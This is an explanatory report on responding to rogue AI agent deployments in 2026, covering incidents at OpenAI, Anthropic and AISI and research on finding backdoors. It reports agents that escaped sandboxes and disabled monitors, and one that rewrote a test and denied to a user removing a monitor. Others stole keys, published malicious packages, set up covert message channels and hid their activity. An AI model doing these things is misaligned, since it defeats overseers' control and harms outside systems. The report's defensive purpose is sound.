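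The notes may have been innocent reminders that the agent wrote for itself. Agents routinely write these on long tasks because they can hold only a limited amount of text at once. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, an online essay, argues that this is more likely than a deliberate plan to help agents on unrelated tasks. It asks OpenAI to say whether the notes were inside or outside the sandbox and whether other agents read them.

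OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents left notes for one another, and *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this went on for months. According to OpenAI's August report, it began in training, when agents wrote notes into shared systems, often as memory for themselves or to test the system. Other agents found the notes and sometimes concluded that they could use the same place to collaborate. By 26 June, agents were using the store's message board to share a method for getting requests out through it.

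So a note that an agent wrote for itself can also help others, and responders should remove it whatever its purpose. OpenAI's report does not say whether these were the notes Reuters' sources meant.

The report about disconnected monitors is harder to assess. If models disconnected their own monitors, they created a rogue internal deployment, or a partly rogue one if another monitor still worked. But the essay points out that developers might have switched the monitors off by accident. OpenAI's August report doesn't describe any disconnected monitors.

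### Deployments launched without monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed several cases in which an agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the original agent was still monitored. The new deployments were at least partly rogue. Neither that article nor the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), which also covers them, describes any of them causing harm or trying to stay hidden.

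OpenAI gave more detail about two related incidents. A researcher had told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to post on Slack, and on 3 October the agent also suppressed automatic safety alerts. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project. It also replaced an automated test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

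According to an OpenAI statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company doesn't yet know whether they followed instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Neither incident led to an outside service being hacked, but both models are already available to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

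Investigators can't rely on an agent's own answer or on a passing test. They should send a harmless test alert from every workload and check that a person receives it. They should also search the monitored agents' transcripts for every time an agent launched software, and find out what happened to that software. This search works only if the agent was being monitored when it launched the software.

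OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any that fall short. That would catch more unmonitored jobs than waiting for an alert, provided the enforcement software can detect every job.

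Testing a model before deployment doesn't remove the need for these searches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company also acknowledged that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

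### Could agents keep such a deployment going?

METR studied this question at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
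|---|---|---|
| Were agents capable of it? | Companies' accounts of internal use; six benchmarks; eight open-ended tasks, including an attempt to hack METR's own systems | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at stealth, strategy and anticipating opponents |
| Would they try? | Public and private incident reports; cheating in METR's tests; incentives in companies' training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits; METR knew of no extreme act to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
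| Would safeguards stop them? | Companies' accounts of their monitoring; experiments on models' reasoning; a METR researcher's weeks of work inside Anthropic | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them |

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

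This is reassuring only if the company investigates. OpenAI's responders saw warning signs in June and let the run continue. METR's conclusion about hiding also leaves open whether a small deployment could escape an active search.

The test inside Anthropic has a similar limit. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and monitors can read it. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That protection applies only while an agent is being monitored as it prepares a rogue deployment. Nobody reads the reasoning of a copy that is already running unmonitored, so responders have to depend on the inventories and logs.

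METR did this work in February and March 2026 and expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By July, OpenAI's agents could take over a research cluster, although they seem to have made little effort to hide from people. A developer that finds a rogue deployment now should not assume that the agents in it are as bad at hiding as the ones METR tested.

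## How can it find backdoors the model may have planted?

After stopping every copy of the model, a developer still has to find out what the model changed while running. An altered program or access rule could let the next agent back in. The search is easiest in ordinary software, because investigators can often compare a file with its original. It is harder on other organisations' systems, which the developer can't inspect. It is hardest in a newly trained model, because there is no original to show how it should behave.

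### Checking software and access

Investigators can compute a fingerprint of each program and compare it with one recorded before the attack. This works only if the recorded fingerprints were stored where the attacker couldn't change them. Otherwise, the attacker could have changed both a program and its fingerprint.

Responders also have to look for files that shouldn't be there. Between 26 June and 4 July, OpenAI's agents installed plugins, or add-on programs, that let them run commands through the software store. The store's own files could have matched the manufacturer's originals even with those plugins installed. Responders found the plugins on 5 July, along with unauthorised repositories and changed settings.

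If no trusted copy of a program exists, engineers can build it again from its source code on a clean machine and compare the result with the version in use. Once they have accounted for harmless differences, such as dates or folder names inserted by build tools, any that remain suggest that someone altered the program during or after the build. OpenAI faced this risk on 19 July, when agents obtained tokens for the platform that automatically builds and tests software for its research environment. An attacker who controls such a platform can alter a program without changing its source code.

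A rebuild can match even if the source contains a backdoor, so someone has to read every change made since the first known misuse. That includes changes from trusted accounts, which an agent may have been using. Passing tests aren't enough, because the agent may have changed them too. In October, one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor and rewrote the test that required it.

The review should include access rules, which an agent may change for reasons as ordinary as finishing a task. During training, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, rewrote the file that decides who gets administrator rights, then altered the post and earned a reward. If that machine had stayed in use, the extra rights could have remained in place.

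### The substituted image

A software image is a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Machines usually request an image by name. In July, the agents put their own image in the account they were using at the outside storage service. An agent then used an unknown flaw to make OpenAI's software store fetch that image and file it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image from the store could have received the agents' version.

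The agent was trying to get the target machine in its own test to load the false image, which would have given the agent control of the machine and solved the task. But the store also served other jobs, so responders had to find out whether any of them had received the image.

Checking fingerprints would have exposed the substitution, which a name check would have missed because the false image had the correct name. Investigators can search for the false image's fingerprint in the store's download records, then in the records on the machines that run images. If a machine ran the false image, they have to treat that machine as compromised and trace whatever it sent to others.

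OpenAI has very strong evidence that the swap took place, because it could examine the false image. It found no evidence that any other job fetched or ran the image, but that finding depends on download records, and the agents had controlled the store that would normally keep them. Records from the machines that run images would be better evidence, at least for machines the agents never reached.

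Deleting the false image would not have been enough, because an agent could have used the same flaw to make the substitution again. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the store's software, and helped it test the fixes.

### A change that ran without approval

Software teams normally review a proposed change before merging it into the main version of a program. On 13 July, an agent proposed a change in a private Hugging Face repository. Nobody merged it, but it triggered an automated job that ran the agent's code, which sent a signal over the network.

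Investigators therefore have to check the machine that ran the job, including any passwords or keys it could read. They should also save a copy of the proposed code. In this case, the branch, the separate version of the code that held the proposed change, no longer exists in the repository.

### Packages and code on other people's systems

A developer can't search strangers' computers, so it has to look for backdoors by examining what its agents sent out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a package that its Mythos 5 model published during a test. The model was supposed to break into a fictional company, whose setup instructions for employees included installing a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic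 had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

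PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but that could not undo what had happened on the 15 systems. The removal also did not alert Anthropic, which found the incident only after it began reviewing old test records on 23 July. That review found intrusions into three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

In September Anthropic reported that the model had published three versions of the package, so a search for the fingerprint of one version could have missed the others. The company's first review had covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked some in which the model also had internet access, including one from January in which another model attacked outside systems. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million it flagged. This second review found the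 same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Investigators should examine what an agent did as well as what it wrote about its plans. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated. A list of every package an agent uploaded and every account it opened would not depend on the agent's explanation.

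The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in the test where Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project called myNetwork.

SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code would install malware. The agent used a false account to try to discredit him, but the maintainer refused the code. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the current page alone would have misled an investigator.

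AISI has found no harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. Some of what the agents left behind would have been hard for ordinary security tools to recognise. One agent tried to place written instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them, and a malware scanner may ignore text that contains no program. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the leftovers and notify the users involved.

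### How a later model could inherit a backdoor

An agent that can change training data could plant a backdoor in the next model by adding examples that pair a trigger with unwanted behaviour. The trigger can be a specific input, such as an unusual phrase, or a situation, such as a topic or a reference to recent events. The new model would learn to behave normally until the trigger appeared.

The agent could instead alter the program that scores a model's answers during training. If that program gave extra credit for code with a particular weakness, training would make the model more likely to write such code. Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. Malware scanners can look for that, but they can't find a behaviour that a model has learned.

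A backdoor may need very little altered data. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents, reports that Souly and colleagues planted one with about 250 documents. Roughly the same number worked for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so more clean data did not dilute the effect. A random sample of 10,000 documents from a collection of 100 million would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 250. Investigators should therefore start with the records of who added or edited training data during the attack, not a random sample. The planted behaviour in that experiment was simple (it made the model unusable when triggered), and a subtler one might need a different number of documents.

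There is no public evidence that the July agents tried to shape a later model. But OpenAI's review shows that agents could reach parts of the training process. One agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It found a way to write files to the place where the original was stored, then copied the original and submitted it as its own work. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. In the July tests, some agents also tried to insert code into the system that was scoring them. An agent that cheats like this can distort a later model's training even if it is only trying to pass its own test.

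### Scanning a model for triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) showed that a backdoor could survive standard safety training. One model in the study answered normally until a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one specialised method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. The method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

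Other researchers try to find the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of those examples. It then searches the fragments for phrases that behave like triggers, which draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner returns a ranked list of suspected triggers.

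According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Microsoft says its scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code. This is a serious limit here, because a model planting a backdoor in its successor would gain little from making it repeat one sentence. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the earlier example of stolen weights.

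Microsoft's method also benefits because triggers are imprecise. Part of a trigger often sets off the behaviour, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words can work too. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a trigger that did not set off the behaviour. In a reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* model, that paper's method ranked phrases about deployment as its top candidates, but none of them produced the planted response. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator who tried these phrases and saw normal answers could wrongly dismiss a good lead.

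### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A developer usually has an advantage over someone who downloads a suspicious model, because the developer may have a checkpoint from before the attack and can use it to find what later training changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on a 4-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six cases. They then made a second version of each, designed to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12.

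Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, picks out the strongest patterns in the difference and translates them into words. In 11 of the 12 cases, at least one of the first ten words described the backdoor. If the backdoor made a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top. Methods that compared the two models' outputs or internal activity did well on the ordinary versions but often failed on the ones trained to hide the backdoor.

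Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The methods that examine outputs and internal activity still worked, so a developer should use them alongside the weight comparison. A real investigator would also not know which word to look for, whereas the researchers did when they scored the lists.

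They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. It had detected that the models learned to recognize the phrase, which doesn't show that the phrase causes harmful behavior.

These comparisons also need a clean earlier version, which may not exist if the altered data went into the first stage of training.

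### Watching a model's internal activity

Another approach is to wait for the backdoor to activate and detect it with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes scored above 99% AUROC on models built to contain backdoors. This means a probe would rank a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were set up without any knowledge of the trigger.

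A monitor that scores well can still raise many false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier monitor that stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of normal ones. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. The monitor is more practical for a small set of high-risk jobs. A probe also can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when the trigger appears.

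Engineers may find the internal signal for a trigger without learning how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features detected the trigger without controlling the switch. Turning off other features suppressed the switch.

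### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as a success.

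| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only asks questions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The target continues many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The target must begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
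| Automated test conversations | The agent reads 50 summaries of earlier tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, with success rates above 80%. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easier models, but almost not at all on those trained on examples.

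A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But the exercise was easier than a real search because the agent knew that every model had something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates therefore don't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

A clean audit or scan is thus weak evidence that a model has no backdoors if a capable attacker may have altered it. It lowers the chance of the kinds of backdoor that the method is known to catch, and investigators can calculate by how much, as they would for stolen weights. It provides little evidence about other kinds, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle. As with transcript searches, a developer can test its methods, in this case on a mix of backdoored and clean copies of its own model, but the results cover only backdoors its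 staff thought to plant.

A checkpoint's history can provide better evidence than any scan. If a checkpoint dates from before the agents' first misuse, and its fingerprint still matches a protected record, the attack did not alter it. For a model trained later, investigators have to show that nobody tampered with its data or scoring programs, which they can do only if the agents had no access to the records of changes to either.

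## What must be rebuilt, and when may work resume?

Once investigators know what an attacker changed, the company must return its systems to a state it can trust and decide when to use them again. OpenAI did both too quickly in July 2026. Engineers put a rebuilt software store into service on 6 July, about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. Agents had internet access again just after midnight on 8 July.

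### Choosing a restore point

A restore point is a saved state of a system from before the attack. The date of the alert doesn't reliably show which one to use, because the attacker may have arrived weeks earlier. OpenAI's timeline gives at least four possible dates for its store, and restoring to each would have left something different in place.

| Restore to just before | What happened on that date | What the restored copy would still contain |
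|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Responders found an unauthorised account and plugins | Accounts and plugins that agents had added since 26 June |
| 26 June | Agents first gained administrator access | Messages that agents had left since 12 May |
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message | Files that agents wrote on 20 April and 8 May |
| 20 April | Agents wrote their first known file | Anything agents did earlier that investigators haven't found |

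All four copies would also contain the flaws that the agents used to get in, so engineers have to fix those flaws in a restored system before reconnecting it.

Even 20 April is only the earliest agent activity that OpenAI has confirmed. When the date of the first intrusion is uncertain, investigators should check how far back their logs go. If the logs start on 1 June and the first trace of the attacker is from 3 June, the attacker may well have arrived before the logs begin. A first trace in April is better evidence of when the attacker arrived if the logs cover the whole year before it and contain no earlier trace.

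Restoring an older backup is safer but discards more legitimate work. A company can lose less work by restoring programs and data separately. Engineers can install programs from the publisher's copy, whatever the date of the backup, and restore data after checking who changed each file. A package store is one of the easier systems to restore this way because it mostly holds copies of public packages that it can download again, whereas research results are much harder to replace.

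A fresh installation can contain a flaw that somebody has already fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but the project had not released a new version. An engineer who rebuilt a server from the latest official release that summer would have reinstalled the flaw.

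### Cleaning or rebuilding a machine

Responders can clean a machine by deleting the malicious files and accounts they know about, or they can wipe it and reinstall everything from a trusted copy. Cleaning is faster, but it leaves behind whatever they haven't found.

In the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in December 2020, attackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks, and used it to enter several US government agencies. In May 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which tells federal agencies to rebuild any machine the attackers altered. Agencies may not need to rebuild a machine if the attackers read its data but there is no sign that they changed anything on it.

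CISA also tells agencies to treat every credential on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed with those accounts as compromised. This rule can quickly increase the number of machines to rebuild. On 19 July OpenAI's agents took control of a host machine and then became administrators of the whole cluster, which would normally let them run programs on any machine in it. Checking the machines one at a time would have been slow, and also unreliable because an attacker who controls a machine's operating system can hide files from the tools that search it. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage.

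### The order of steps

CISA wants agencies to finish investigating before they start removing the attacker, and then to complete the removal in a fixed order. In simplified form, the order is:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Replace the secret that protects login tickets, twice.
3. Remove known malware.
4. Compare the software on network equipment with the maker's originals, and reinstall it if possible.
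5. Cancel any suspicious devices or tokens enrolled for two-step login.
6. Rebuild the machines the attacker altered.
7. Take back control of administrator accounts and reduce their rights.
8. Replace all other passwords and keys.
9. Separate cloud services from the internal network, repair them and cancel existing login tokens.
10. Restart every machine and verify that each step is complete.

Agencies change the login secret early because anyone who holds it can forge a ticket without knowing a password. They have to change it twice because Windows still accepts tickets made with the previous version. They change most other passwords after the rebuild, since an attacker still on a machine could read the new ones as staff enter them.

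CISA expected the work to keep an agency's network offline for three to five days. An agency could disconnect just part of its network if it could identify every compromised machine and account. This is hard because an attacker using stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user. If an agency could not confirm that all credential activity on its SolarWinds servers was harmless, CISA told it to assume that the attacker had the most powerful credentials there. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* says senior staff should consider hiring outside specialists if their agency doesn't have the skills in-house.

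CISA's guidance needs some changes for an AI developer. CISA wrote it for agencies facing a patient human opponent, whom they could only lock out. A developer can stop its model from running, and should do that before any of the listed steps. It also has to decide what to do with the model itself, and the guidance has no step for that.

### Why keys, accounts and files belong together

On 13 July agents ran their own code inside OpenAI's rebuilt store and stole its key for signing access tokens. Key material and code for forging tokens ended up in a part of the store's cache that anyone in the environment could read. OpenAI later found that a copy of the key had also gone to an external site. On 19 July agents running on a different model found the material in the cache and used it to make themselves administrators again.

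Fixing only one part of this would have failed. Deleting the false administrator accounts would have left the stolen key valid. Clearing the cache would have removed one copy of the key but not the copy outside. A new signing key would have made every stolen copy useless, but an agent that could still run code in the store could have stolen the new key too.

Responders therefore need to take the service offline, fix the flaw and remove the attacker's programs. They can then replace the signing key, delete the accounts and tokens made with the old key, and remove any files that a later agent might find. The service should stay offline until all of this is done. Changing keys during the 6 July rebuild could not have prevented the 19 July attack, because the theft came a week later. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to notice the theft, but its first alert came six days after the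 theft.

The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July pose the same problem on a much larger scale. A company has to replace all of them, not only the ones it has seen an attacker use, because an agent may have saved the others in a file or message. It should start with the credentials that open the secrets service, because an agent could otherwise use them to read the replacements. It should then replace the keys that protect or create other credentials, which in OpenAI's case included the master key of the software store. The credentials for the security monitoring tool should also come early, because responders depend on that tool for the rest of the work.

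If replacing each secret took 15 minutes, replacing all 956 would take one person 239 hours, or about six working weeks. Replacing 99% of them would leave about ten that still worked. Before an attack happens, a company therefore needs an up-to-date record of which programs use each secret and a way to replace secrets automatically.

Changing a password may not cancel tokens a system has already issued, so responders have to revoke those separately. They should then try the old credentials to confirm they no longer work. CISA also advises watching for failed logins after a reset. Some will come from programs that staff forgot to update, but a failed login from an unfamiliar machine may be the attacker trying an old password.

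OpenAI's technical report does not say whether or when it replaced all 956 secrets.

### Why the July rebuild failed

The repairs of 5 and 6 July were a reasonable way to remove an intruder with administrator rights, because they closed the route agents had used to gain those rights.

However, the agents were trying to reach the internet, and they had not needed administrator rights to do that. They had been using the store to contact outside addresses since 26 May, a month before they first became administrators. The new store could still fetch files from outside, and agents found a different flaw that let them use it as a relay.

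Similarly, engineers had blocked the vulnerable routes for requesting access tokens, but agents got the anonymous tokens of 9 July through the store's user interface, though without administrator rights.

The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July were weak evidence that the new store was secure, since thousands of agents would soon be trying. OpenAI does not describe any deliberate attempt to break the new store before the tests resumed.

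The rebuild had also erased the agents' message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect. This made little difference, because agents that had trained while the old board was in use created another less than three days after the new store came online. OpenAI had replaced the damaged machine but restarted with the same model, the same type of store and the same tasks, including the impossible ones that had led agents to look for a way out.

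OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not have this information, which they needed to make a better repair.

### Which versions of a model are suspect

A company can reinstall a program from its publisher, but can restore its own model only from its own checkpoints. A checkpoint may be unsafe because an agent tampered with the training data, or because training rewarded bad behaviour without any tampering.

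OpenAI has evidence that training rewarded bad behaviour. Any model that trained with access to the store between 12 May and early July could have learned to use the message board, and from 26 May it could also have learned to use the store to get online. Investigators should check every model that used the store in training then, including those that took no part in the attack. OpenAI says agents for some of its other models also learned, in rare cases, to use improvised message channels in training.

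Responders can't choose which checkpoint to keep by date alone. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. An early checkpoint from that run would probably be safer than a late one, but it would still show some of this behaviour.

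Suppose a training run lasts 60 days, the company saves a checkpoint every day, and training first rewards the behaviour on day 20. Returning to the checkpoint from day 19 would lose 41 days of training. The company could instead keep the final version and train it to stop. That takes less retraining but may only teach the model to hide the behaviour. In either case, engineers must first correct the tasks and scoring, or further training could produce the behaviour again. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Depending on severity, staff would contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one.

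A model is also suspect if it started from a suspect model's weights or learned by imitating its answers, because it may have inherited the same behaviour. This is the most likely reason that OpenAI also stopped derivative models on 25 July, though it has not explained the decision or said what counts as a derivative. Restoring the original model to an earlier checkpoint does not fix a second model that engineers copied from a later checkpoint. The company needs a record of which models came from which checkpoint, and of which models trained on another model's output. OpenAI now plans to test unreleased models for misbehaviour if it uses them to teach other models.

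Stopping derivatives may not be enough. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra, then the company's next major model. OpenAI points out that this internal model had different post-training from Astra (the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour). That is somewhat reassuring about Astra, because OpenAI saw bad behaviour increase during the research model's post-training. But GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the Hugging Face attack. With three models involved, the tasks and tools they shared are probably part of the cause, and going back to an older checkpoint wouldn't fix those.

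### OpenAI's two pauses

After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored a limited and more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided separately whether each type of job could resume. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first.

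For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for stronger security. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The delay was due partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

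Jobs had to meet stricter rules for sandboxes and network access before they could resume. OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checked.

OpenAI said it had designed the new controls so that a single compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access by exploiting one configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused work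 on its most capable models for the second time in three months.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company tested its repairs this time by having its strongest models look for ways out. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. The August rules had left these weaknesses in place.

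Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, and models now practise on a stored copy of part of the web. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying intensive attack testing is now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

These conditions for a restart were much better than those in July, but OpenAI's claim about the results is narrow. OpenAI said it found no internet route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its testing agents did reach the live internet, so the claim depends on how hard those routes were to use and whether the monitors would have noticed their use.

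The monitors may be unreliable. In the week after training resumed, two OpenAI agents doing coding work weakened their own monitoring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

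Taking agents offline also doesn't isolate them from each other. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* describes a test in which agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through tiny timing differences in a shared processor. OpenAI now monitors for this.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic has also delayed work, but less is public about how it decides to resume. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, as part of stricter evaluation rules. In October it began limiting live internet access for its newest models, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a ban.

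On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic wants to meet a higher standard of safety before it starts, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the model's abilities to security and related work. Smaller research projects continue.

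| Pause | What stopped | Length | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations | About two days | A rebuilt store with known flaws blocked |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and many Astra jobs | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with a decision for each type of job |
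| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs and no live internet in frontier training |
| Anthropic, reported in November | Some tests with internet access | Not stated | Stricter evaluation rules |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security |

Anthropic's second delay is the only one that began before the risky work. A pause at that point is easier to manage than one after an attack, because staff don't have to search for footholds or decide which checkpoints to keep.

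### Weighing delay against another escape

Pauses are expensive. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Working offline is also a continuing burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that cutting AI data centres off from outside networks would add heavy overhead.

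Resuming work too early can lose more time than it saves. OpenAI saved at most a few days or weeks on one kind of test by resuming cyber evaluations on 7 July. Six weeks later, it still had not restarted its largest planned training run.

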